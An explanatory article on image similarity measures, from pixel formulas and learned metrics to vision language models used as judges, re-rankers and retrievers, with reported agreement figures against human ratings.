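# Vision language models as judges of image similarity: origins, uses and reliability

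## How image similarity is measured

Image similarity is the degree to which two pictures look alike, and a similarity measure is any procedure that takes two pictures and returns a number for it. Engineers use these measures to check how much a compression method damages a photograph, to find pictures in a large collection that resemble a given one, and to grade the output of image generators. For decades the measures were formulas, but more recently researchers have begun to use vision language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text, as similarity judges by asking them in words how alike two pictures are.

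How similar two images are depends on which aspect is compared. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026) shows two photographs of cars in the same paint, shot from about the same distance, with the cars facing different ways. Someone choosing a colour would call the photographs nearly the same, while someone checking whether an editing program had kept the car's pose would call them different, and both would be right. A computer stores each photograph only as a grid of numbers, so somebody has to decide which differences between the grids count, and how much.

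Image similarity measures are usually tested by how well they agree with people's judgments. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) argued in *Image Quality Assessment* that when people will view the images, their opinion is the only correct standard. Collecting opinions is slow, inconvenient and expensive, so researchers use formulas instead.

### Pixels and patches

The simplest formula is the mean squared error (MSE). It subtracts each pixel value in one image from the value at the same place in the other, squares the differences and averages them over all N pixels:

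MSE = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Identical images score 0. Many papers report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) instead, which is the same quantity on a logarithmic scale.

Mean squared error (MSE) does not account for how pixels relate to one another. Wang, Bovik and colleagues distorted a photograph of boats in five ways and adjusted each distortion until the MSE was 210. Adding about 14.5 grey levels to every pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255, gives that MSE and makes the photograph slightly brighter. Blur and heavy JPEG compression visibly spoiled the picture at the same MSE.

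Their alternative, the structural similarity index (SSIM), slides a small window of 11 by 11 pixels across both images. In each window it compares the mean brightness (μ), the contrast (the standard deviation, σ) and the structure, meaning how well the two patterns correlate once brightness and contrast are out of the way. The product of the three comparisons simplifies to

SSIM(x, y) = ((2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂))

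where σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two windows, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the fraction stable in dark or flat regions. The average over all windows is the score for the image. The brightened boats score 0.99, the blurred ones 0.71 and the compressed ones 0.69, which is much closer to what a viewer would report. On 344 compressed photographs with human ratings, SSIM also predicted the ratings better than PSNR and the two other models in the comparison.

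SSIM is mathematically guaranteed to give the same score whichever image comes first, never to exceed 1, and to reach 1 only when the two images are identical.

A weakness of both MSE and SSIM is that they compare only what lies at the same position in the two images. If a car faces the other way in the second image, most patches no longer match, even if its colour is the same.

### Measures that learn from human choices

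By 2018 neural networks that could name the objects in photographs offered better raw material. Such a network processes an image in layers, and each layer produces a stack of maps, called channels, that respond to features such as edges and textures. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, measured the distance between these maps and called the result LPIPS, for learned perceptual image patch similarity. The calculation passes both images through the same network and scales the features at every position to length one. It then subtracts one set from the other, multiplies each channel's difference by a weight w, squares, averages over positions and adds up the layers:

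d(x, x₀) = Σ over layers of (1/HW) Σ over positions of ‖w ⊙ (ŷ − ŷ₀)‖²

Here ŷ and ŷ₀ are the scaled features of the two images, H and W are the height and width of the layer's maps, and ⊙ means channel-by-channel multiplication. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) describes LPIPS as a weighted mean squared error between feature maps. This description is fair because LPIPS keeps the old formula but applies it to features instead of pixels.

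Zhang and colleagues fitted the channel weights to human judgments. They collected 484,000 judgments on patches of 64 by 64 pixels, mostly by asking people which of two distorted patches was closer to the original. They then adjusted the weights (1,472 for the VGG network) until the distances predicted the answers.

Even without that adjustment, three standard networks picked the same patch as a randomly chosen rater 67.0% to 68.9% of the time, against 63.2% for squared pixel error and 63.1% for SSIM. This gap is larger than it looks, because the raters themselves were only 73.9% consistent, which limits how high any measure can score. When Zhang and colleagues let training change the whole network instead of the channel weights alone, the network fit human choices closely on one kind of distortion, but its agreement with people fell on the output of real image-processing programs.

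Patches of 64 pixels hold little information about pose or layout, so Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) used whole images in *DreamSim*. They generated 100,000 triplets with the image generator Stable Diffusion, each with a reference and two variants from the same prompt, and asked online workers which variant was closer to the reference. Over ten rounds, they removed every triplet on which the workers disagreed, leaving 20,019 triplets with an average of seven votes each.

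DreamSim runs an image through three existing networks, joins their outputs into one long list of numbers, and measures the distance between the lists for two images. In training, the variant that people chose should end up closer to the reference than the rejected one by a margin of at least 0.05, and any shortfall counts as a penalty:

penalty = max(0, 0.05 − (d_rejected − d_chosen))

Tuning the networks to reduce this penalty changed less than 1% of each one's parameters. The joined networks matched the human choice on 90.8% of test triplets before tuning and 96.2% after.

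DreamSim's lead over LPIPS depends on the dataset. When Wang, Nitzan and colleagues ran both measures on both datasets, DreamSim scored 96.2% and LPIPS 76.4% on DreamSim's own triplets, but the two were level on the older patches, at 68.3% and 68.4%. DreamSim's test triplets are ones on which everybody agreed, so the highest possible score on them is close to 100%.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

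An image encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them when each is drawn as an arrow from the origin.

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries. Dividing by the lengths of both arrows makes the result depend only on their directions. DreamSim's distance is one minus this cosine similarity.

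A toy encoder with three outputs shows the calculation. The first number stands for colour (2 for red, −2 for blue), the second for the kind of object (2 for a car) and the third for direction (1 for facing right, −1 for facing left). A red car facing right is (2, 2, 1), a red car facing left is (2, 2, −1), and a blue car facing right is (−2, 2, 1). Each vector has length 3, the square root of 4 + 4 + 1.

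- Red facing right against red facing left: (4 + 4 − 1) / 9 = 0.78
- Red facing right against blue facing right: (−4 + 4 + 1) / 9 = 0.11

This encoder gives the repainted car a much lower similarity score than the turned one, only because it represents colour with larger numbers than direction. A user who cares about pose has no way to specify that. The score is also the same in either order, since a · b equals b · a, and any image compared with itself scores 1.

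Real embeddings have hundreds of unlabeled entries or more, and their meaning depends on how the encoder was trained. OpenAI introduced the best-known encoder, CLIP, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP pairs an image encoder with a text encoder, and OpenAI trained it on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that each training step takes a batch of N image-text pairs, computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text, and adjusts both encoders to raise the scores of the N true pairs and lower those of the mismatched ones. Images that people describe in similar words tend to end up with similar embeddings.

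In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained a one-billion-parameter network by self-supervision, in which the training signal comes from the images themselves rather than from captions. They then trained smaller networks to imitate it. The resulting features beat those of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on most of the benchmarks they tested.

The choice of measure affects which images a similarity search returns. Fu and colleagues found that a picture's nearest neighbours tended to share its object category under OpenCLIP and its background colour under LPIPS.

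These measures are still used, although newer methods start from them. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) uses DreamSim for its main results, after comparing it with LPIPS and a similar metric on 10,000 pairs of texture crops. *What Comes Next?* (2026), a benchmark for models that continue illustrated stories, uses DreamSim and CLIP alongside a panel of three model judges. Across 32 system configurations, average DreamSim distance correlated at −0.98 with CLIP similarity and −0.91 with the judges' image score (negative because distance falls as similarity rises). These correlations are between averages over whole systems, and they can be this strong even if the measures often disagree on single pairs.

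### What a VLM does differently

A VLM cuts an image into small square patches, and its built-in image encoder turns each patch into a vector that the language model can process alongside words. These vectors are the image's tokens, just as short pieces of text are a sentence's tokens. When a prompt contains two images, the model receives a single sequence, for example the tokens of the question, then those of the first image, then those of the second. Information can pass between tokens at every layer of the network, so details of one image can directly affect how the model processes the other. An image encoder used on its own, by contrast, summarizes each image before any comparison starts.

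The main appeal of using a vision language model to measure image similarity is that users can specify what to compare, because the model processes their question in the same sequence as the images. For example, a user can ask whether the cars in two images face the same direction, regardless of their color.

The model then generates its answer one token at a time, assigning a probability at each step to every possible next token, including scores such as 7. With models whose internals are open, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues averaged over these probabilities, so that a 60% chance of "7" and a 40% chance of "8" would count as 7.4. They had to use the written number for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they could reach only through an online service. Some judges write much more than a number. In *VLIC*, Sargent, Gao and colleagues (2025) showed Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash an original photograph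 followed by two compressed versions, and had it describe the flaws of each version and then give a rating from −5 to 5.

A score of this kind is generated text and lacks the guarantees of SSIM or cosine similarity. The model may give a different score when the two images swap places, or give less than a 10 to two copies of the same file. Sargent et al. and Wang, Nitzan et al. both asked their questions in more than one order and combined the answers, because order can change them.

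To restore these guarantees, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues fine-tuned a VLM that treats the two image slots identically and outputs one vector per image instead of a written answer. Its score is the cosine of the two vectors, so it is symmetric and equals 1 for identical images, but it comes without an explanation.

### Three ways to put the question

Most work with similarity judges uses one of three forms. The prompts below are typical of each, with the cars as the example.

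| Form | Images shown | Sample prompt | Correct by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair score | Two | "How similar is the direction in which these two cars face? Give a whole number from 0 (nothing alike) to 10 (the same)." | Does not apply |
| Forced choice (also 2AFC, for two-alternative forced choice) | A reference and two candidates | "The first image is the reference. Which car faces more nearly the same way, A or B?" | 50% |
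| Odd-one-out | Three, with no reference | "Which of these three cars differs most from the others in paint colour: left, middle or right?" | 33% |

Pair scores can be converted into the other two forms. If images A and B score 8 together, A and C score 5, and B and C score 4, then C is the odd one out, and B is the closer candidate when A is the reference. Choices cannot be converted back into pair scores, because a judge that only picks one image out of three gives no number for any pair. A search engine needs such numbers to rank a collection.

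Forced choice and odd-one-out both come from experiments on people. Wang, Nitzan and colleagues collected human data only in these two forms, reasoning that people find it easier to pick the closer image or the odd one out than to score pairs of images consistently.

In forced-choice tests, a rater can attend to colour on one question and shape on the next. Both Zhang and colleagues and Fu and colleagues checked for this problem with a second test that has a right answer, in which people briefly saw two images and said whether they were the same. Measures that did well on the forced choices also did well on this test, with a correlation of 0.93 in Zhang and colleagues' data, so the choices do seem to reflect something more stable than what a rater happens to attend to at the moment.

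These measures may not match everyone's perception. The raters behind the SSIM results were mostly male college students. The later datasets came largely from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and Wang, Nitzan and colleagues concede that their annotators do not represent all viewers.

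## Why VLMs are used to evaluate, re-rank and retrieve

Human judgment remains the standard for image similarity, but nobody can collect new ratings for every image generator, search index or training run. *ImagenWorld* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026) used 20,000 detailed annotations to compare 14 image generators, with three people rating each image. People also disagree with each other. In an older set of ratings used in *VIEScore* (Ku, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), one person's scores correlated with another's at about 0.45, where 1 would mean that both ranked the images in the same order. As with the ratings behind LPIPS, this disagreement limits how closely any automatic judge can match human ratings.

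Fixed measures such as LPIPS and DreamSim take little compute and give repeatable results, but they don't account for the task, and each returns a single number without an explanation. Ku and colleagues made both complaints. One of their examples is CLIP-I, a common test of whether a generated image shows the right subject. It averages the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of generated and real images. CLIP-I has trouble distinguishing subjects that people would describe in nearly the same words, such as two brown terriers, which matters to someone generating pictures of their own dog. Two years later, *T2T-VICL* (2025), a study of models that pick up an image-processing task from examples, repeated the complaint about unexplained numbers and added a VLM's score to its evaluation.

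A user can tell a VLM in the prompt which aspect to compare, and the model can write out a reason before it gives a score. VLMs are also inexpensive to use. Ku and colleagues spent about $500 on access to OpenAI's GPT-4V and GPT-4o for a study of 29 image generators.

### From text judges to image judges

The use of models as judges began with text. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) compared language models' judgments of chatbot answers with those of 58 experts and thousands of members of the public. The strongest models agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with one another.

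*MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this success carried over to models that take images. (MLLM stands for multimodal large language model, another name for a VLM.) The researchers drew 4,414 pairs of an image and an instruction from 14 datasets, on subjects from photo captions to charts and mathematics, and had six VLMs write roughly 17,000 answers. Eleven VLMs then scored single answers from 1 to 5, picked the better of two or declared a tie, and ranked batches from best to worst. Six of the researchers made the same judgments themselves.

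GPT-4V came closest to the researchers' judgments, and did best at comparing two answers. It agreed with them in 77.3% of comparisons without ties and 63.6% with ties, but its scores from 1 to 5 correlated with theirs at only 0.49. The correlation for Google's Gemini was 0.30, mainly because it scored so many answers around 4. Both models were inconsistent when Chen and colleagues asked each question six times. GPT-4V gave the same answer more than half the time for 67.5% of the comparisons, 61.1% of the scores and 41.8% of the rankings, while Gemini did so for 5.4% of the scores.

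Irrelevant features of the text also affected the results. Rewriting answers at greater length without changing their meaning raised GPT-4V's scores by 0.6 points on average and Gemini's by 0.75. LLaVA, an open model, often ranked answers without regard to their content, returning the order ABCD in 88.2% of its rankings when the prompt contained that sequence. Adding reasoning steps before the verdict reduced invented details but also lowered the correlation between GPT-4V's scores and human scores from 0.56 to 0.30 on the ten datasets where Chen and colleagues tried it.

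All of these tests involve grading text about images, which is a different skill from comparing images. On a sample of the comparisons, GPT-4V matched the researchers 86.8% of the time without the picture and 87.8% of the time with a written description in its place, so it must get most of the information it needs from the wording of the answers.

More benchmarks for VLM judges have followed. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reviews five of them, including VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench, and concludes that the field still lacks a critical examination of how reliable these judges are. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) splits judging into ten narrower skills and finds systematic weaknesses in the judges it tested.

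### Judging whether a generated image keeps its subject

Image generators gave VLM judges a task that does require comparing pictures. Some generators accept a reference photograph, so a user can ask for a picture of their own dog on a beach in Brazil. The result should show that dog, not another of the same breed.

Ku and colleagues put the instruction, the reference images and the generated image into one prompt and had the VLM write a rationale followed by several scores from 0 to 10. One group of scores, for consistency, covers whether the image follows the instruction and resembles each reference. The other group, for quality, covers unnatural lighting or shadows and visible flaws such as distortions. The overall score uses only the lowest score in each group:

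overall = √(lowest consistency score × lowest quality score)

Suppose a user supplies photographs of a dog and a hat and asks for an image of the dog wearing the hat. The judge gives the result 9 for following the instruction, 8 for matching the hat, 3 for matching the dog, and 7 and 8 for image quality. The overall score is √(3 × 7), or about 4.6. A plain average of the five scores would be 7, even though the dog in the image doesn't look like the user's dog.

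For the quality scores, Ku and colleagues showed the judge only the generated image. When they included the other images, GPT-4V's correlation with human quality ratings fell from 0.43 to 0.23 on edited pictures, and from 0.30 to 0.07 on pictures that combined several subjects. Adding a worked example to the prompt, which usually helps language models, also lowered agreement on most tasks. The written rationales showed that the models confused the example images with the ones they had to judge. This weakness matters for judging similarity, which always requires at least two images.

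On pictures generated from a reference subject, GPT-4o's overall scores correlated with human ratings at 0.46, close to the 0.47 between two people. The older GPT-4V reached only 0.37 and LLaVA 0.12, both below the 0.42 for cosine similarity between embeddings from DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. Whether a VLM did better than an embedding therefore depended on the VLM. On pictures made by replacing the subject of an existing picture, even GPT-4o's correlation fell to 0.33, compared with 0.47 between people.

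*DreamBench++* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2024) is a larger test of the same ability, with 150 reference images, 1,350 prompts and seven methods of generating personalized images. GPT-4o rated how well each result preserved its subject, from 0 (very poor) to 4 (excellent). The scoring instructions listed shape, colour, texture and any facial features as criteria, and GPT-4o had to summarize the task and plan its approach before scoring. Seven trained annotators followed the same instructions, and at least two scored each image.

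Peng and colleagues chose ratings over comparisons because GPT-4o's answers depended on the order of the images, and because comparisons require more judgments. Rating the output of seven methods for one prompt takes seven judgments, while comparing every pair takes 21. The drawback was that Chen and colleagues had found VLMs better at comparing than at scoring.

Averaged over the seven methods, GPT-4o's correlation with people was 83% as high as the correlation between people, against 61% for CLIP and 51% for DINO. GPT-4o's lead over DINO was widest on IP-Adapter-Plus, a method whose outputs stay very close to the reference image. On that method, the correlation with human scores was −0.04 for DINO and 0.41 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.60 between people. Peng and colleagues observed that DINO's scores depend mostly on overall shape and give little weight to texture or faces. If nearly every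 output has the right shape, DINO would have little basis for telling them apart.

Agreement with people depended on both the prompt and the model. Removing the scoring criteria reduced agreement more than removing any other part of the prompt that Peng and colleagues tested. Step-by-step reasoning and worked examples did not help with subject preservation, in line with the two earlier studies. On another statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o reached 84% of the agreement between people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 74% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 63%.

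These models are now several generations old, but the method is still in use. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues followed Ku's approach with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their best VLM-based scores reached a Kendall accuracy of 0.79. This means that the judge and people put 79% of pairs in the same order, which is about as often as people agree with each other. The explanations were less reliable than the rankings, and the researchers still needed human annotators to identify which objects or regions of an image had gone wrong.

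### Evaluating a shop's recommendations

*VL-CLIP* (Giahi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a working example of the evaluator role at the American retailer Walmart. The system recommends products that look like the one a shopper is viewing. One model crops each product photograph to the product itself, so that a studio background does not affect the comparison. A version of CLIP that the researchers fine-tuned on 7 million fashion and home products then turns the crop into an embedding, and the system recommends the products with the nearest embeddings.

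To measure how good the recommendations were, Giahi and colleagues used GPT-4o. Each request contained two photographs, one of the original product and one of a recommendation, and a prompt asking whether they were similar in visual characteristics such as pattern, style and design. GPT-4o had to answer 0 or 1. The prompt included an example in which two round-neck T-shirts count as similar, but a round-neck and a V-neck do not. The answers went into a standard measure of search quality:

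Precision@k = (number of 1s among the top k recommendations) / k

If GPT-4o accepts four of the top five recommendations for a product, Precision@5 is 0.8 for that product, and the system's score is the average over many products. The new system scored 0.978 on Walmart's products, against 0.868 for ordinary CLIP. On a public dataset of Google Shopping products, which the researchers had not used for training, the new system scored 0.895 and CLIP scored 0.542.

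The prompt was lenient and not entirely consistent. It also told GPT-4o to give a 1 whenever two products were of the same type and shared some of their main characteristics, so a round-neck and a V-neck T-shirt with the same print would get a 1. The high absolute scores are therefore weak evidence that the products looked alike. The ranking of the systems is more informative, provided that GPT-4o was equally lenient with all of them. A four-week trial gave some independent support, as shoppers clicked on the new recommendations 18.6% more often than on the old ones, but clicks can't show whether GPT-4o was right about any particular pair.

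A judge's scores can also serve as a reward in training. An image generator produces pictures, the judge scores them, and training adjusts the generator to produce more pictures like those that scored well. Sargent and colleagues used a VLM's preferences in this way to train an image compressor. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* gives aligning models, as well as evaluating them, as a reason to develop good judges.

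### Re-ranking a short list

In Walmart's test, a wrong answer from GPT-4o distorted a reported score but did not affect shoppers. A re-ranker is a slower, more thorough model that re-orders the short list returned by a fast search. Its scores decide which results appear at the top, so its mistakes affect users directly.

*ImageGem* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested a VLM in this role with data from Civitai, a website where people share AI-generated images and the models that made them. A conventional recommender, which relies on users' past behaviour, first chose ten candidates for each user from about a million images. Pixtral-12B, an open VLM, then described what the user's five most recent images had in common, covering subject, visual features, artistic style and background.

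Next, Pixtral compared each candidate with that description and gave it up to 100 points:

- Up to 60 points for overall similarity: 20 for the type of subject, 15 for artistic style, 15 for colours and mood, and 10 for the setting.
- Up to 40 points for details: 20 for key features such as hair, clothing or fur, 10 for pose and expression, and 10 for composition and other small elements.

The model gave each image a score and a brief explanation, and the system sorted the candidates by score. Because the scores changed between requests and with the order of the candidates, Guo and colleagues scored random subsets of the list several times and averaged the results.

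In a test with 20 users, each user's latest image was hidden among the candidates. The re-ranker placed it at position 2.4 on average, compared with 2.9 for ItemKNN, a conventional method that scores items by their similarity to the user's earlier ones. However, ItemKNN scored slightly higher on NDCG@5 (0.71 against 0.67), a measure that gives extra credit for the top places. Twenty users are too few to show which method is better.

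At Alibaba, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker*, built a re-ranker for general use. Each request contains an instruction that defines relevance, a query and one candidate. Both the query and the candidate can be text, an image, a video or a mixture. The model must answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate meets the requirements, but the system does not simply take the word. It takes the model's raw scores for the two possible words, called logits, and computes

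score = sigmoid(logit(yes) − logit(no)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If the "yes" and "no" logits are equal, the score is 0.5. If the "yes" logit is higher by 2, the score is 0.88, and if it is higher by 4, the score is 0.98. The scores from a yes-or-no question can therefore rank a hundred candidates, which GPT-4o's answers of 0 or 1 in the Walmart test could not do.

The re-ranker processes the query and the candidate together, so it has to run once for every pair. One collection that Li and colleagues used to test search has 2 million images and 10,000 queries. Running a re-ranker on every pair would take 20 billion passes through the model, while running it on the best 100 candidates per query would take one million.

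In their re-ranking tests, a fast search supplied the top 100 candidates. Re-ordering them raised the average retrieval score from 73.4 to 75.2 with a 2-billion-parameter re-ranker and to 79.2 with an 8-billion-parameter one. The gains varied by task, and on image tasks the smaller re-ranker lowered the score slightly, from 74.8 to 74.0.

### Retrieving with embeddings made by a VLM

VLMs are now used for the fast search as well. Since 2024, several groups have turned them into embedding models such as E5-V, GME and VLM2Vec. Qwen3-VL-Embedding, the companion to Alibaba's re-ranker, takes as input an instruction (by default "Represent the user's input"), the item itself and an end-of-text marker. The embedding is the network's internal vector at that marker, which can summarize the whole input because each position in the sequence can draw on everything before it. It has 2,048 numbers in the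 smaller model and 4,096 in the larger, and the search compares embeddings by cosine similarity.

This design gives users more control than CLIP does, because they can change the instruction or combine a photograph with words in one query, such as a picture of a car with the text "the same model in blue". In January 2026 the larger version ranked first, with a score of 77.8, on MMEB-V2, a collection of 78 datasets for testing embedding models.

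Like every image encoder, it may still lose details that only matter in relation to the other image before the comparison starts. Li and colleagues tried to make up for this by training the embedding model to imitate the re-ranker. For each query, the re-ranker scored one correct candidate and several wrong ones, and the embedding model learned to distribute its cosine similarities across the candidates in a similar way. In the 2-billion-parameter model, this raised the image retrieval score from 72.4 to 78.8 but lowered image classification from 71.2 to 61.8. Merging the versions from before and after this training gave 74.8 for retrieval and 70.3 for classification. Such training can also carry the re-ranker's scoring patterns, including its mistakes, into every later search, even one that doesn't use the re-ranker.

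In retrieval-augmented generation, the system also gives the retrieved items to a model as evidence for its answer. Suppose a driver photographs an unfamiliar warning light and asks what it means. The system embeds the photograph, finds the most similar pictures in a library of car manuals, perhaps re-ranks them, and puts the best few into a VLM's prompt with the question. The VLM then has to work out which picture shows the same light before it can use the explanation printed beside it. The system therefore compares images once during the search and again while answering, though the driver may see only the answer.

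### Image against image, or image against text

Ku and Peng's subject scores and Walmart's test of similar products compare one image with another, but much of this work does not. Giahi and colleagues also had GPT-4o check photographs against written searches such as "Teal floral print blouse". GPT-4o accepted the new system's top result 86% of the time and ordinary CLIP's 38% of the time, a much wider gap than in the test with two photographs.

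ImageGem's re-ranker starts from images but compares each candidate with a written description, so details missing from the description cannot affect the score. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues had a VLM rank new images by their similarity to nine of a user's favourite pictures. Alibaba's models can compare an image with either text or other images, but the image-retrieval examples that Li and colleagues generated for training all used text queries.

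A vision language model's success at matching pictures with captions is weak evidence that it can judge how similar two pictures are. A written query names the features that count, and the model can check them one at a time. But to compare two photographs, the model has to find the differences and decide which are important, unless the prompt names an aspect to compare.

Using a VLM for evaluation, re-ranking, retrieval or reward assumes that it can compare its inputs reliably. In February 2025, researchers examining this assumption found no systematic framework for testing it, although VLMs were already being used for these tasks.

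## How closely VLM judgments match people's

The most direct test of a similarity judge is to give it questions that people have already answered and count how often the answers match. The count means little unless the model and the people were judging the same kind of similarity, so anyone setting up a judge first has to decide what "similar" should mean.

### Similar in what respect

Philosophers and psychologists argued about similarity long before VLMs existed, and *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) sets out both sides. The philosopher Nelson Goodman claimed in 1972 that calling two things similar is meaningless until someone adds in what respect. He compared similarity to motion, which also needs a frame of reference. Any two things share countless properties (a car and a plum are both lighter than the Moon) and differ in countless others. Counting shared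 properties therefore can't show how similar two things are until someone decides which properties matter.

Experiments partly support Goodman. People rated a snake and a raccoon as much more alike in the context of pets than with no context. Beginners in physics group problems by surface features, while experts group them by the underlying principle. Young children who see an object and hear "Can you find another wug?" rely more on shape than children who hear "Can you find another one?"

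Medin and colleagues still thought the concept of similarity was worth keeping. People agree fairly well about how similar things are even when nobody specifies in what respect, and Medin and colleagues argued that comparing two things systematically makes some respects stand out. They acknowledged that critics could reply that people may agree only because experimenters choose materials in which little varies except the property they have in mind.

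Image similarity datasets often limit comparisons that people might judge differently. Zhang and colleagues chose tiny patches partly to keep raters from judging similarity by different criteria, and Fu and colleagues discarded every triplet on which their raters disagreed. A VLM that does well on such data may do much worse on photographs that differ in several ways at once, unless the prompt names the aspect to compare.

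### How often people agree with each other

Raters still disagree when they know the aspect, so researchers usually report a model's score next to the human consensus, meaning how often two randomly chosen raters give the same answer. Zhang and colleagues introduced the calculation for forced choices. If a share p of the raters picks one candidate and 1 − p picks the other, two random answers match with probability p² + (1 − p)². For odd-one-out questions, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues add up the squares of three vote shares:

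consensus = y₁² + y₂² + y₃²

A model's score is its human agreement, the share of raters who gave the same answer as the model, averaged over all questions.

Suppose five people pick the odd one out among three cars, and their votes split 3, 1 and 1. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the consensus, the sum of their squares, is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44. A model that picks the majority's choice scores 0.60, above the consensus.

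The same thing happens whenever the options that received votes did not receive equal numbers. No share is larger than the biggest one, y_max, and the shares add up to 1, so

y₁² + y₂² + y₃² ≤ y_max × (y₁ + y₂ + y₃) = y_max

The left side is the consensus, and the right side is the score of a judge that always gives the most popular answer. Disagreement among raters limits a judge's score to the average size of the majority, which is higher than the consensus.

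The formula also flatters people slightly. It draws two answers from the same five votes, so it can draw one person's vote twice. In the example, five people form ten pairs, and only the three pairs within the majority agree, which gives 0.30 instead of 0.44. With n votes per question, the correction is

agreement between two different people = (n × consensus − 1) / (n − 1)

Zhang and colleagues collected five judgments for each test question. Their consensus of 73.9% therefore corresponds to about 67% agreement between two different people.

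### Compressed photographs

In December 2025, Sargent and colleagues published the most favourable forced-choice results for a VLM. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare two altered versions of an image with the original, describe the versions' flaws, and then rate them. They instructed the model to give changes in meaning more weight than changes in texture, and to use extreme ratings sparingly. They ran the prompt several times with different random seeds, showing the two versions in both orders, and combined the results by voting. The model's agreement with people rose with the number of runs, then levelled off.

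They tried this on BAPPS, Zhang and colleagues' dataset of image patches, and on 5,401 comparisons of compressed photographs, each rated by at least three people.

| Judge | Patches (BAPPS) | Compressed photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One human rater | 74.0% | 72.2% |
| LPIPS | 69.6% | 92.3% |
| DreamSim | 68.1% | not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.4% | 83.8% |

On the patches, Gemini did as well as LPIPS, even though Zhang and colleagues had fitted LPIPS to human choices on about 150,000 similar patch comparisons and Sargent and colleagues did not train Gemini for the task. Gemini may still have seen relevant data, since Wang and colleagues note that the training mixtures of some recent VLMs include similarity benchmarks such as DreamSim's. The human figure for the patches is almost identical to Zhang and colleagues' consensus, so the gap between Gemini and a single person may be smaller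 than the 4.6 points in the table.

On the compressed photographs, Gemini beat the human rater by almost 12 points. Sargent and colleagues explain that these images stay very close to the original, which makes people's answers noisy. Their scoring of the human rater adds to the effect, because they compared one rater's answer with the average of the others'. They probably scored LPIPS and Gemini against averaged answers too, because if LPIPS had matched individual raters 92% of the time, the raters would have matched one another at least 86% of the time.

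Suppose, for example, that in every comparison 75% of people would find version A closer to the original. A judge that always answers A matches the majority of three raters in 84% of comparisons, while a fourth rater, who picks A three times out of four, matches it in only 67%. The judge's 17-point lead comes entirely from its greater consistency. Gemini's result on compressed photographs could likewise reflect human-level perception with less noise. LPIPS, which needs far less computation, did even better on the same images.

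Sargent and colleagues then used the judgments to train an image compressor. It stores a photograph as a short code, and its decoder rebuilds the image with some randomness, so one code can produce slightly different images. Gemini picked the better of two rebuilt images, and training adjusted the compressor to favour images like the winner. To reduce noise, the researchers used a pair only if LPIPS picked the same winner.

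People compared the results in a large study on MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. The study rated the compressors with Elo, the system used to rank chess players. At the stronger of two compression levels, the compressor trained with both Gemini and LPIPS scored 858, against 838 for one trained with LPIPS alone. At the weaker level, the scores were 1,112 and 1,103. Leads of 20 and 9 points mean that people would prefer the first compressor in about 53% and 51% of comparisons, so adding Gemini to LPIPS helped only slightly.

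Gemini's preferences were also useful on their own. On a measure of how far the rebuilt images as a group differ from the originals (lower is better), the compressor scored 82.3 without this extra training, 67.8 with both judges and 67.7 with Gemini alone.

In one failed experiment, the researchers had Gemini transcribe any text in the original and rebuilt images, and rewarded the compressor for keeping the two transcripts similar. The compressor learned to blot out the text, because a blank differs from the original by at most the length of the original text, while a garbled version can differ by more.

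### A perceptual map of 360 rocks

*Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (Sanders, Dickson and colleagues, 2025) tested overall similarity between different objects, whereas the compression study dealt with small defects in two versions of one picture. It used 360 photographs of rocks, 12 from each of 30 geological categories, for which psychologists had already collected human ratings. GPT-4o and several open VLMs rated the similarity of all 64,620 possible pairs from 1 to 9, replying with only a number.

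Most models' ratings correlated strongly with people's when averaged over pairs of categories. VLMs did best, followed by CLIP image encoders and then networks trained only to classify images. For individual pairs of images, the correlation was modest for every model. Sanders and colleagues attribute this mainly to having only one or two human ratings for most pairs. The study is therefore good evidence about broad patterns of similarity but not about any single score.

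GPT-4o used the low end of the scale more than people did. A second prompt that encouraged mid-range scores spread the ratings out but barely changed their order, and ratings from the two prompts correlated at 0.92. So a VLM can rank pairs sensibly even if a given score indicates a different degree of similarity than it would from a person.

Sanders and colleagues then used nonmetric multidimensional scaling to turn each set of ratings into a map. This technique represents each rock as a point, here in eight dimensions, and moves the points until the order of the distances between them matches the order of the ratings as closely as possible. Pairs rated more similar should end up closer together. The axes of such a map have no meaning at first, so the researchers rotated, reflected, shifted and stretched each model's map to line it up with one made from human ratings, whose axes correspond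 to properties such as lightness and grain size.

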